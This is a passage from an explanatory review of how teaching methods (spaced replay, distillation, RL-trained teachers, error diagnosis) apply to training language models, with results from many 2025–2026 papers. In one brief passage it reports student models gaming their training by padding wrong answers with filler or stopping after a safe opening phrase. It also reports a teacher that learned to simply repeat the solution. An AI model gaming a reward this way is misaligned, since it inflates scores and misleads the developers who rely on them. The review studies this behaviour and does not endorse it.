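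3. It converts perplexity into a recall score, q. A perplexity below 50 earns a 5, and one of 5,000 or more earns a 0.
4. The model trains on the batch. The score comes from before this step, since testing the model afterwards would be like testing a pupil who has just seen the answer.
5. The program updates the ease factor, which can never fall below 1.3:

new ease = old ease + 0.1 − (5 − q) × (0.08 + 0.02 × (5 − q))

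6. If the score is 3 or more, the next gap is one step after the first success and six after the second. After that, it is the previous gap multiplied by the ease factor, rounded up. A score below 3 sets the gap back to one step and the count of successes back to zero.

Suppose a passage is first due at step 1 and scores 4 every time except at step 61, when it scores 2. A score of 4 leaves the ease factor unchanged, because 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0, and a score of 2 lowers it by 0.32.

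| Review at step | Score | Ease factor | Next gap | Next due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 15 | 23 |
| 23 | 4 | 2.5 | 38 | 61 |
| 61 | 2 | 2.18 | 1 | 62 |
| 62 | 4 | 2.18 | 1 | 63 |
| 63 | 4 | 2.18 | 6 | 69 |
| 69 | 4 | 2.18 | 14 | 83 |

After the lapse, the third gap is 14 steps instead of 15, because the program now rates the passage as slightly harder. These are the earliest possible review times, since a due passage may have to wait for space in a batch.

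### What the schedule achieved

Atreya and colleagues updated two small models on newer Wikipedia text, then asked each 500 multiple-choice questions about the old material and 500 about the new. They compared their method with plain continued training on new text and with uniform replay, which used the same share of old passages but picked them at random. For the smaller model, they also tried replaying whichever passages had the highest perplexity, with no schedule. The percentages of correct answers were roughly:

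| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B, old | TinyLlama 1.1B, new | Llama 3.2 3B, old | Llama 3.2 3B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54 | 13 | 50 | 40 |
| New text only | 12 | 17 | 43 | 42 |
| Uniform replay | 25 | 14 | 46 | 40 |
| Hardest passages first | 27 | 39 | not tested | not tested |
| Spaced Repetition Training | 49 | 20 | 52 | 42 |

TinyLlama kept almost all of its old knowledge when trained with the schedule, but lost more than half of it with uniform replay. In the larger model, the schedule beat uniform replay by about five points. With the schedule, the larger model also kept its skill at school mathematics, scoring 77% on a standard test, compared with 39% after training on new text only and 7% after uniform replay. Atreya and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the scheduling, not the amount of old material.

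There are reasons to doubt this. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. TinyLlama scored only 12% after plain training, which suggests that it had often stopped giving usable answers. The schedule may have partly worked by preserving the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

The small amount of replay also makes it hard to see how the gaps between reviews could explain a 24-point advantage over uniform replay. According to Atreya and colleagues, training lasted for about one pass through the new text. For Wikipedia, that meant 31,729 new passages and, at one old passage for every four new ones, about 7,900 reviews of old passages. There were also 31,729 old passages, so at least three-quarters of them were never reviewed.

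Even if the scheduling caused the gains, these comparisons don't show that basing it on human memory helped. Showing that would require a comparison with a schedule whose gaps also grow but whose numbers aren't based on human memory. The closest test compared three starting ease factors on questions about computer code. SuperMemo-2's value of 2.5 did best, with 23% correct overall against 13% for a value of 1.5, though both scores are again below chance. The perplexity cut-offs, which have no counterpart in human flashcards, mattered at least as much. Halving them reduced the score from 23% to 11%, and raising them by half reduced it to 5%.

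### Measuring a model's days

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a model's forgetting has the same general shape as a person's before borrowing a human review schedule. The study trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks and tracked its loss, a measure of prediction error, on earlier tasks. The loss on those tasks rose by 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps of a new task, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300, so the model forgot about seven times faster early on than later.

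People also forget quickly at first and then more slowly, but the model's forgetting has a different cause. Its weights changed most at the start of each task and less as training continued. What a model forgets depends on what else it learns. If nobody trains it for a year, its weights stay the same and it forgets nothing.

Feng and colleagues therefore measure time by how far the weights have moved. One "model day" is the total movement during the first 24 steps of a task. They replay stored examples on model days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30, a pattern taken from human review schedules. For example, if the first 24 steps move the weights by 12 units, the day 4 replay happens when the total reaches 48 units, however many steps that takes. The day 7 replay fell between about step 140 and step 180, depending on the task.

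They also ran the comparison that is missing from the work on Spaced Repetition Training, testing several schedules with the same total amount of replay:

| Schedule in model days | Average score after the last task | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human pattern: 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Doubling: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| Squares: 1, 4, 9, 16 | 41.5 | −3.2 |
| Even gaps: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 40.9 | −3.6 |
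| Human pattern reversed: 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Growing gaps between reviews did better than even ones, and much better than shrinking ones. But simple doubling, which requires no study of memory, came within 0.2 points of the human pattern and led to slightly less forgetting. The two schedules are so alike that a large difference would have been surprising. When Feng and colleagues kept the human pattern but counted days in training steps instead of weight changes, the score fell by 1.2 points. Measuring time in a way that suited the model therefore affected the score about six times as much as choosing the human pattern over doubling.

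Feng and colleagues still describe the human pattern as more refined than the alternatives, but they say they do not assume any biological equivalence between human cognition and model training. They also say a fixed human-inspired pattern may not be best for every task.

### A separate memory for each example

The method in *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a tutor's learner model. It gives every stored example a memory strength that fades over time. The strength fades faster for examples that are difficult for the model, and more slowly after each review. Replay favours the weakest examples, and the gaps between replay sessions grow. With the default settings, the first three gaps are about 100, 148 and 214 steps.

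Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eleven tasks. They report 57% accuracy on school science questions with their replay schedule, 43% with replay at fixed intervals, and 39% with no replay. The gains on most other tasks were much smaller. In a separate comparison of schedules, average accuracy was 76.1% with a constant gap of 3, 77.8% with the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15, and 78.5% with the human pattern of 1, 2, 4, 7, 15.

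The human pattern's lead of 0.7 points is weak evidence that human-specific knowledge helps. All runs used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the result would vary with a different one. The human pattern also includes more replays than the 1, 3, 7, 15 schedule over the same period, which alone could explain the lead.

Another table in *MSSR*, which reports a similar comparison with different numbers, probably has a mislabelled column. The column is headed as forgetting and appears to show that the human pattern causes the most, but its figures exactly match each schedule's gain in accuracy over fixed replay. Lu and colleagues call the human forgetting curve a "heuristic inspiration" and do not assume that language models forget as people do.

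### Where the resemblance breaks down

Experiments with image-recognition networks also suggest that the timing of reviews matters, but not that human timing is best. In *Do Your Best and Get Enough Rest for Continual Learning*, Kang, Seifer and colleagues (2025) showed a network several altered versions of each picture at once, then waited longer before showing that picture again, keeping the total amount of training the same. Making the gap three or four times longer than usual improved retention, while even longer gaps made it worse. Human learning has a similar trade-off, but the researchers found the best gap by trying several on the networks.

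The resemblance is weaker for individual examples, which models often don't forget steadily between reviews the way Settles and Meeder's formula assumes people do. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Pretraining via LFR Pedagogy*, Prakriya, Yen and colleagues (2024) tracked a 300-million-parameter language model's perplexity on blocks of its training text. For 78.5% of the blocks, the model got worse at predicting the text at some point and then improved again, usually more than once. A model can presumably relearn a passage without reviewing it, by training on a related one.

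Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, found the same irregularity in image classifiers. Fewer than 1% of the training images showed a steady decline, the only pattern an Ebbinghaus-style curve can describe. They then showed the classifiers easily forgotten images more often, but none of 48 comparisons with random selection found a reliable difference. A modest benefit is still possible, because the experiment could only detect differences of about four percentage points or more. The images also stayed in training throughout, so the study is weak evidence about a model that has moved on to a new task.

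The best-supported lesson is to bring old material back often while a model is changing quickly, and less often once it stabilizes. This counts against the argument that teaching people is useful only to people, which assumed that no AI system has to deal with a learner that forgets. Models forget during training, and a technique developed for people seems to help them. This would be expected if teaching is one skill that can be applied to different learners by swapping the model of the learner.

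The partial claim still holds, but more narrowly. Most of the benefit of spacing turns out not to depend on human memory, so spacing is a weaker example of a technique specific to people than it first appeared. Only the numbers remain specific to people, such as how many days a particular learner takes to forget a word. In the two direct comparisons, schedules with human-derived numbers scored 0.2 and 0.7 points higher than schedules with other growing gaps, and either difference could be due to chance.

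None of these experiments involved an AI that teaches people. Researchers read about human memory and wrote the schedules themselves, so the results don't show that training a model as a tutor would make it better at managing its own learning. An agent that oversaw its own further training might schedule replay, but it would have to base the schedule on measurements of its own forgetting, not on Duolingo's records of when people forget Spanish words.

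## Whether a model teacher must fit its student

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. Skill at fitting lessons to learners is useful there only if some teachers suit a student better than others.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the target is the token that comes next in some text. In distillation, the target can instead be all the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets because they give weight to several tokens.

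Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine the two targets in one loss. Leaving out a minor term that keeps training stable, it is:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−log q(x)] + λ × τ² × [−Σ p_τ(a) × log q_τ(a)]

- x is the token that really comes next, and q(x) is the student's probability for it.
- p_τ(a) and q_τ(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a token a, and Σ adds up over the whole vocabulary.
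- τ (tau) is the temperature, which divides the raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and the factor τ² makes up for the weaker signal.
- λ (lambda) is the weight on imitating the teacher instead of the text.

Suppose a text says that the pump will not start because of a faulty relay, and the models have to predict the last word. With invented numbers, only three candidates and a temperature of 1:

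| | relay | fuse | pipe | Loss against the text | Loss against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Student A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.51 | 1.12 |

The text alone can't separate the two students, since both give "relay" 60%. The soft targets penalise student B for giving "pipe" a higher probability than "fuse". If λ is 0.5, the combined losses are 0.70 and 0.81. Raising the temperature to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to 47%, 33% and 19%, which would put more emphasis on the unlikely words. Busbridge and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students.

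### Scoring what the student writes

A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still train the student on text the teacher wrote. Either way, the student learns from text that isn't its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out the drawback that a student in use has to continue its own text, including kinds of mistakes it may never have seen in training.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write and the teacher score. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe the most common version:

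1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and works out what probability it would have given each token at that point.
3. Each token gets a score of log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the student writes that the relay has failed, so the owner should replace the fuse. If the student gave "relay" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is log 3, or +1.1. If the student gave "fuse" 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3. A word scores zero if both models give it the same probability. The student gets a correction at the word where it went wrong, whereas the tutors trained by reinforcement learning got one reward for a whole dialogue.

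AI companies used both kinds of distillation in 2026. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that they still compress large models into small ones, sometimes by training the small model on the large one's text. The newer use is merging specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, then combining them in one student through on-policy distillation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes fine-tuning on example text, followed by on-policy distillation from several teachers.

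These teachers are usually no bigger than their students. Hugging Face notes that they tend to be copies of the same base model, each trained further in one domain. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the Super model's student is the version from which the teachers branched off. Developers can thus match teacher and student closely by starting both from the same model, without giving either model any information about the other.

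### Whether copying a teacher counts as teaching

A teacher model doesn't need any representation of the student for distillation to work. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses two large models as sources of written solutions, with no access to their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning. When designing their experiments, Busbridge and colleagues assumed that learning from a teacher's signal is much like learning from a fixed dataset.

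The student ends up able to work without the teacher, which is the aim of teaching. But the developer chooses the teacher, the problems and when to stop. So in plain distillation the developer does the teaching, and the teacher model is closer to a textbook. It supplies subject knowledge but does not diagnose errors, track what the student knows or choose the next step.

On-policy distillation is more like marking homework, since the teacher scores what the student wrote. But the same text would get the same scores if another model had written it. The procedure also doesn't check whether the student needs correcting. Li and colleagues took a student that reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics and used its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost all of its gains. A larger teacher from the same family lowered the student's performance to about the same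 level, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student.

The teacher doesn't even have to be right. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, gave a student with 1.5 billion parameters two possible teachers. One was a version of the student with extra reinforcement learning, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model made with the same recipe as the student. Before distillation, the student averaged 25.5% on six sets of competition problems. Training on 7,000 problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had got wrong raised this to 31.6%. Training with the larger teacher on 7,000 problems it had got right left the student at 24.9%. (Each teacher had only one try at each problem, so it might have solved some of the "wrong" ones on another attempt.)

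Yang and colleagues think the student learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open and where to commit to one. When they gave another teacher the successful teacher's pattern of uncertainty but kept its own preferences among words, the student improved. People can also pick up good habits from someone whose answers are wrong, but a tutor would normally want to correct the answers too.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

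The strongest available teacher can produce a worse student than a weaker teacher would, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues studied it with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, training the students only on the teacher's soft targets so that the text itself could not confound the comparison. As the teacher improved, the student improved at first, then leveled off, and eventually got worse. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. The gap is therefore a difference in learning ability, which depends only partly on size.

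They offer a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a task has four parts, each of which needs a strength of 1, and a model has limited capacity, so the squares of its strengths can add up to at most 2. A teacher that covers only the first two parts can give each its full strength, while a teacher that covers all four can give each only about 0.71. The broader teacher is better overall, with a total error of 0.59 instead of 1.41. But a student that can represent only the first two parts copies the broader teacher's weaker strengths on those parts and can't learn the other two, so its error rises from 1.41 to 1.47.

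Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, tested this kind of explanation by changing the student instead of the teacher. They measured prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. Without a teacher, their student of about 0.4 billion parameters scored 0.896. The best teachers, with 1.3 and 2.0 billion parameters, lowered that to 0.871, but one with 3.9 billion lowered it only to 0.873. They then changed the student so that its final internal state at each token fed into the next, which added about 3% to its parameters. With this change, the student's score improved from 0.860 to 0.851 as the teachers got larger, then levelled off.

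That fits the idea that the original student lacked the capacity to use a stronger teacher. But the reversal was tiny compared with the benefit of having any of these teachers, and Huang and colleagues say that their trends do not establish statistically significant differences. Running each token through the same layers several times also gave the student more computation. This improved its predictions but did not remove the reversal, so more computation is evidently not enough by itself.

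### Weak teachers

If stronger teachers are not always better, weaker ones may not be useless. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and with six amounts of text. They paired each with the same student, which had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. For every pair they tried six weights on the teacher's signal and kept the best. The table gives the change in the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks, relative to training without a teacher:

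| Teacher's training text | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

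The strongest teacher helped the student less than a teacher of the student's own size that was trained on the same amount of data. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher was smaller than the student and trained on less data (30 billion tokens), yet the student's accuracy rose by 1.3%.

These are relative changes from an accuracy of about 40%, so 1.3% is only about half a percentage point. Choosing the best of six weights after seeing the results also favours distillation. The smallest teacher's results rise and fall as its training grows, which suggests that differences of half a percent are mostly noise. The 30-billion-token teacher also made the student slightly worse at predicting text, both text like its training data and text from other sources.

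The evidence is better for a teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of text but from a different random starting point. It improved the student on all three measures, including a 3.5% gain in predicting text from other sources. Such a teacher has no obvious advantage over its student, so the benefit may come partly from the soft targets themselves, which carry more information than a single correct word. Lu and Liu found that weak teachers worked best when their predictions were given a low weight, so the student still learned mostly from the text.

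### Which teacher suits a small student

On-policy distillation gives a separate reason to prefer a teacher close to the student. In the version that scores only the tokens the student writes, the teacher can't reward a good step that never appears. If the student gives the right step a 0.1% chance, it will take that step about once in a thousand attempts. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, show that related methods share this limit even when the teacher scores every possible token, because each correction is multiplied by the student's current probability for that token. A teacher therefore has little immediate effect on steps the student would almost never take, though it can strengthen those the student already takes fairly often.

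Armandpour and colleagues compared eight teachers for students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Three were larger models. The others were the student itself with extra help in its prompt, such as a correct solution or a summary of one. They did not train any students. Instead, they had each student complete many answers from different points, to estimate which next tokens led to success. They then measured how well each teacher's correction lined up with the change that would most improve the student's chances. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the correction is irrelevant, and −1 means it points the wrong way. These are some of the averages on BoolQ, a set of reading questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

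| Teacher | 0.6B student, BoolQ | 0.6B student, MMLU | 1.7B student, BoolQ | 1.7B student, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a correct solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Student with a summarised solution | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

The smaller student did best with itself as the teacher. For the larger student, an 8-billion-parameter model was the best teacher on BoolQ but not on MMLU. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a signal is useful only if the student can make sense of it, and that a much larger model reasons too differently for a small student to follow.

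All these scores are close to zero, and their margins of error, about 0.02 to 0.04, often overlap. For the larger student on BoolQ, giving more weight to important tokens puts the summarised solution ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model. The study therefore gives more support to choosing a teacher for the particular student and task than to any rule about size.

Training experiments show bigger differences. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of four teachers. The strongest model, which had 4 billion parameters and extra reinforcement learning, was the worst teacher, and its student stayed near 2% on a set of competition problems. The best teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of extra training. The students of the two weaker teachers improved faster at first but ended up behind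 its student.

Similarity alone doesn't make a good teacher either. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the teachers that failed were already uncertain in nearly the same places as their students, so the students had little to copy. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that a teacher needs both a way of reasoning compatible with the student's and something new to teach. When the two models were too different, Li and colleagues could often make the training work by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's own text, which exposed it to steps it would never write itself.

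### Slightly beyond the learner's level

Wang and colleagues describe the best teacher as one whose reasoning is "both advanced and bridgeable" for the student. This sounds like the familiar advice to set people work slightly beyond what they can already do. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called what a learner can do with help but not alone the zone of proximal development. The summarised solutions are a closer parallel to human teaching. They helped the larger student more than full solutions did but had mixed effects on the smaller one, much as worked examples help beginners but become less useful to people who know more.

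*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes how a teacher model may take a step from which it can finish a problem but its student can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clever substitution solves an equation in two lines. After making the substitution, the teacher succeeds 95% of the time and the student only 10%, but the student succeeds 40% of the time with its own slower method. Ordinary distillation would push the student towards the substitution. The proposed method would not, because it weights the teacher's advice by how much it changes the student's own chance of success, which here falls by 30 percentage points.

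A teacher's extra information can also mislead the student. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DOPD* that giving hints to the teacher but not the student helped the student slightly at first but harmed it later in training. Part of the teacher's advantage came from hints the student would never have, and the student did not gain them by copying the teacher's confidence. A person learning from a tutor who reads from the answer key has the same difficulty.

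Unlike human teaching, distillation adjusts the student's weights directly, using a numerical correction at every token. A teacher of people can only offer words and tasks that the learner has to interpret. A model student also gets far more practice. Lu and Liu's student trained on 50 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 800 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. A lesson that changes a model very slightly can still be worthwhile when there are millions more like it, but a pupil with an hour a week needs each example to teach much more.

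The student model also doesn't get tired, and it can't lose heart as Max did when his instructor corrected a mistake he had not made. Its training goes wrong in other ways. Some of the student models that Wang and colleagues trained raised their average scores by padding wrong answers with filler, and others by stopping after a safe opening phrase. A pupil might also pad an essay, but Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by limiting the size of the corrections and didn't have to restore the models' interest in mathematics.

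Developers can also find a good fit by trial and error, as Lu and Liu did with 24 teachers, or by estimating how often the student succeeds, as in *When to Follow the Teacher*. Some researchers also reward the teacher model when its student understands. In each case, the teaching has to fit a particular model's probabilities and success rate, which developers can measure without knowing how quickly people forget or how many new things they can hold in mind.

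## Language models trained to teach other language models

In distillation, the teacher model has usually learned to solve problems rather than explain them. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) instead trained a model, which they called a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, to explain. It receives each problem with a correct solution and writes an explanation that leads from the problem to the solution. Its reward depends on how a student model responds to that explanation. Sakana AI, the Japanese company where all three work, compares this with human teaching, since a good teacher doesn't have to rediscover a theorem to explain it.

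### Two terms in the reward

The first term measures whether the explanation helps the student reach the solution. The second measures how much the explanation would surprise a student who had seen only the question:

reward = solution term − λ × surprise term

solution term = average of log P_S(s | q, t) + α × lowest log P_S(s | q, t)

surprise term = average of KL(P_T(t | q, s) ‖ P_S(t | q)) + α × highest KL(P_T(t | q, s) ‖ P_S(t | q))

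- q is the question, s is the correct solution and t is the teacher's explanation.
- P_S(s | q, t) is the student's probability for each token of the solution, given the question and the explanation.
- P_T(t | q, s) is the teacher's set of probabilities at each token of the explanation, with the solution in view. P_S(t | q) is the student's set at the same token, given only the question and the explanation so far.
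- KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero if they are identical, and large if the teacher is confident of a token that the student thought unlikely.
- λ (lambda) weights the surprise term, and α (alpha) gives extra weight to the single worst token. Cetin and colleagues set them to 3 and 0.01.

Suppose the question is to solve 3(x − 2) + 4 = 19, and the solution is just "7". One explanation states that the answer is 7. Another subtracts 4, divides by 3 and adds 2. With invented numbers, and leaving out the small α terms:

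| Explanation | Student's probability for "7" afterwards | Solution term | Surprise term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 99% | −0.01 | 0.60 | −1.81 |
| Works through the steps | 90% | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.26 |

The solution term alone favours stating the answer, because a language model is very likely to write "7" when "7" is already in its input. The surprise term favours the longer explanation instead. With the solution in its input, the teacher gives "7" a probability near 1, while the student, which has only the question, gives it a lower one. The student might have written each step of the longer explanation itself.

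Cetin and colleagues confirmed this by training a teacher without the surprise term. It learned to repeat the solution, and students trained on its explanations averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, down from 39.2% before any teaching. The tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty also learned to give the solution. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues needed a judge to discourage this, but Cetin and colleagues needed only the student's own probabilities.

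The α terms prevent a teacher from offsetting one baffling step with easy ones, which it could do if only the average counted. A teacher trained without them wrote highly repetitive explanations, almost twice as long as those of a much larger model used for comparison, and its students averaged 47.4% instead of 49.5%.

### What the students gained

The teacher had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 17,000 maths and coding problems. It then wrote explanations for the same problems, and the students trained on those. For comparison, other students trained on solutions to the same problems by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, which the company Bespoke Labs had cleaned up. At test time the students had no explanations and faced new problems. These are their average scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH 500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond):

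| Student | Examples | Before teaching | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by the trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

(Sakana AI's announcement gives 26.3% against 18.9% for the smaller student. Those figures match the relative improvement over the untaught student, not the scores.)

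With 17,000 examples, the advantage is small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each student answered each problem once. One extra correct answer there accounts for 1.1 points of the 2.9-point gap between the 7B students and most of the 1.8-point gap between the 32B students. The gaps of five to six points with 1,000 examples are more convincing.

DeepSeek-R1 also contributed to the winning teacher, which was trained on some of R1's cleaned-up solutions before reinforcement learning began. Cetin and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by starting both teachers from the same 7B model. They trained the second teacher to solve problems, then had it write lessons. After both teachers' students had a further round of reinforcement learning, the solver's students scored 38.6%, or 43.9% if another model first tidied up the lessons, while the students of the model trained to teach scored 50.5%.

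The teacher also wrote useful explanations for a number puzzle it had never trained on, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target number. Student models trained on these explanations did better than those that practised the puzzle directly by reinforcement learning. At least some of what the teacher had learned therefore applied to more than one subject.

The teaching was much less closely tied to a particular student. The reward came from a 7B student model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and Cetin and colleagues found that using a different student barely changed the rewards. The 7B and 32B students then got explanations from the same teacher, which didn't check what either of them already knew, so its work was closer to writing a good textbook than to tutoring.

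### Teachers that follow one student

The models and benchmarks in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far stronger. Later work has mostly tried to fit the teacher more closely to its student. The simplest approach, described in *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), is to have several candidate teachers reword the same problems, then pick the one whose wording is least surprising to the student. This is close to the surprise term, but the teacher needs no training. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) describes training the teacher to finish the student's own incomplete attempts, as a tutor might continue from a pupil's working instead of starting again.

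In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) kept adjusting the teacher while the student trained. A program marked each of the student's answers right or wrong, and the teacher divided the credit or blame among the answer's steps. After each batch, the teacher also trained on the student's attempts, which made it more likely to continue in ways that led to right answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 27.5% on three sets of competition problems when it learned from the marks alone, 29.9% with a fixed teacher and 31.1% with an adapting teacher. Adapting the teacher added 1.0 to 1.5 points in all four combinations of student and training method.

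After being adapted to their students, the teachers became worse at solving problems themselves, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. That supports the premise that learning to teach doesn't make a model better at other things, although the cause may be that these teachers had trained on a weaker model's work. A developer can avoid losing this ability by keeping a copy of the original teacher.

### Finding the first wrong turn

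The equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 has one solution, but the algebra produces two candidates, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3. The second makes x − 5 negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. A model studied in *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) only sometimes checked for this.

The DiagEvo method uses three models. A challenger writes questions, a solver practises on them, and a diagnostician compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same question to find the earliest difference in reasoning. In one example, both attempts used the same algebra, but only the successful one checked that x was greater than 5. The diagnostician recorded the cause as a missing domain check and filed it under the skill of checking conditions after algebraic steps.

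The challenger then wrote new questions that required such a check. In one, the solver had to find the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. It accepted both 3 and −2 in an early attempt and answered 1, but in a later attempt it tested both in the original equation and answered 3. Once the solver's answers to such questions agreed at least 70% of the time on average, the program marked the cause as mastered and stopped targeting it. The program could still combine a mastered cause with an active one in a single question, as a teacher mixes an old topic into practice on a new one. A new failure would make the cause active again.

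A solver with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.4% on five sets of maths problems before training, 67.8% after training with an earlier self-play method that had no diagnosis, and 72.3% after training with DiagEvo. When Wei and colleagues let the challenger write questions freely but kept the rest of DiagEvo, the solver reached 69.5%, so diagnosis and the practice built on it account for roughly 2.8 points. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostician with a 235-billion-parameter one added only another point.

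The method has no answer key, so it counts the solver's most common answer as right. "Mastered" therefore means only that the solver answers consistently. Wei and colleagues checked the most common answers to 200 questions against human-verified answers. After five rounds, 75% were right with the full method, compared with 65% for a version with no diagnoses and a looser filter on questions.

This method would miss the mistake made by Max, the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. He would answer 253 every time, so 253 would be treated as the correct answer and there would be no conflicting attempt to compare it with. A tutor has to find consistent errors like this as well as the inconsistent ones DiagEvo can detect. DiagEvo also doesn't include questions designed to distinguish between two possible causes of an error, like Max's second subtraction problem.

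### Explaining only where it should help

An older experiment asked whether a teacher could tell in advance which questions were worth explaining. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, limited how many of the student's questions the teacher could explain. The teacher saw a few examples of how the student answered with and without help, then estimated for each new question:

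expected benefit = student's probability of the right answer with an explanation − its probability without one

If the teacher estimates that an explanation would raise the student's probability of answering correctly from 30% to 80% on one question and from 85% to 90% on another, it should explain the first.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the student got 58% right alone and 63% when the teacher explained every question. When the teacher explained only the 40% of questions with the highest expected benefit, the student got 71% right. The teacher's explanations were sometimes bad, so it helped to skip questions the student was already likely to get right. But the 71% result overstates the teacher's ability, because the teacher knew the right answers when it ranked the questions. When it used its own answers instead, ranking the questions added at most about two percentage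 points over choosing them at random, with explanations for a fifth of the questions.

Saha and colleagues also tried personalising the explanations by showing the teacher human-written explanations that had corrected this particular student's mistakes. With a larger teacher and student, this improved accuracy by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the benefit of personalising was less clear than the benefit of choosing what to explain.

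The student could also apply what it had been shown to other questions. Its accuracy on questions without explanations rose from 55% to 61.6% after five rounds in which the teacher explained two examples at a time. It reached 59% with the same examples but no explanations. The examples stayed in the student's prompt throughout, so it could still refer to them when it was tested.

These models are now very old, but newer work has found a related pattern. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) reports that replacing one of a student's reasoning steps with a teacher's helps more in failed attempts than in successful ones, and helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, correcting one mistake may not be enough because an attempt may contain several.

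### Hints that disappear

In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use one language model to diagnose another's problems, help it selectively, and gradually withdraw the help. They take the idea from research on human education, where scaffolding means temporary support that lets a learner do something slightly too hard for them. The teacher is GPT-5.5, which they did not train to teach. Every ten training steps, it reads the student's successes and failures, works out what is going wrong, and writes advice to add to some of the student's prompts.

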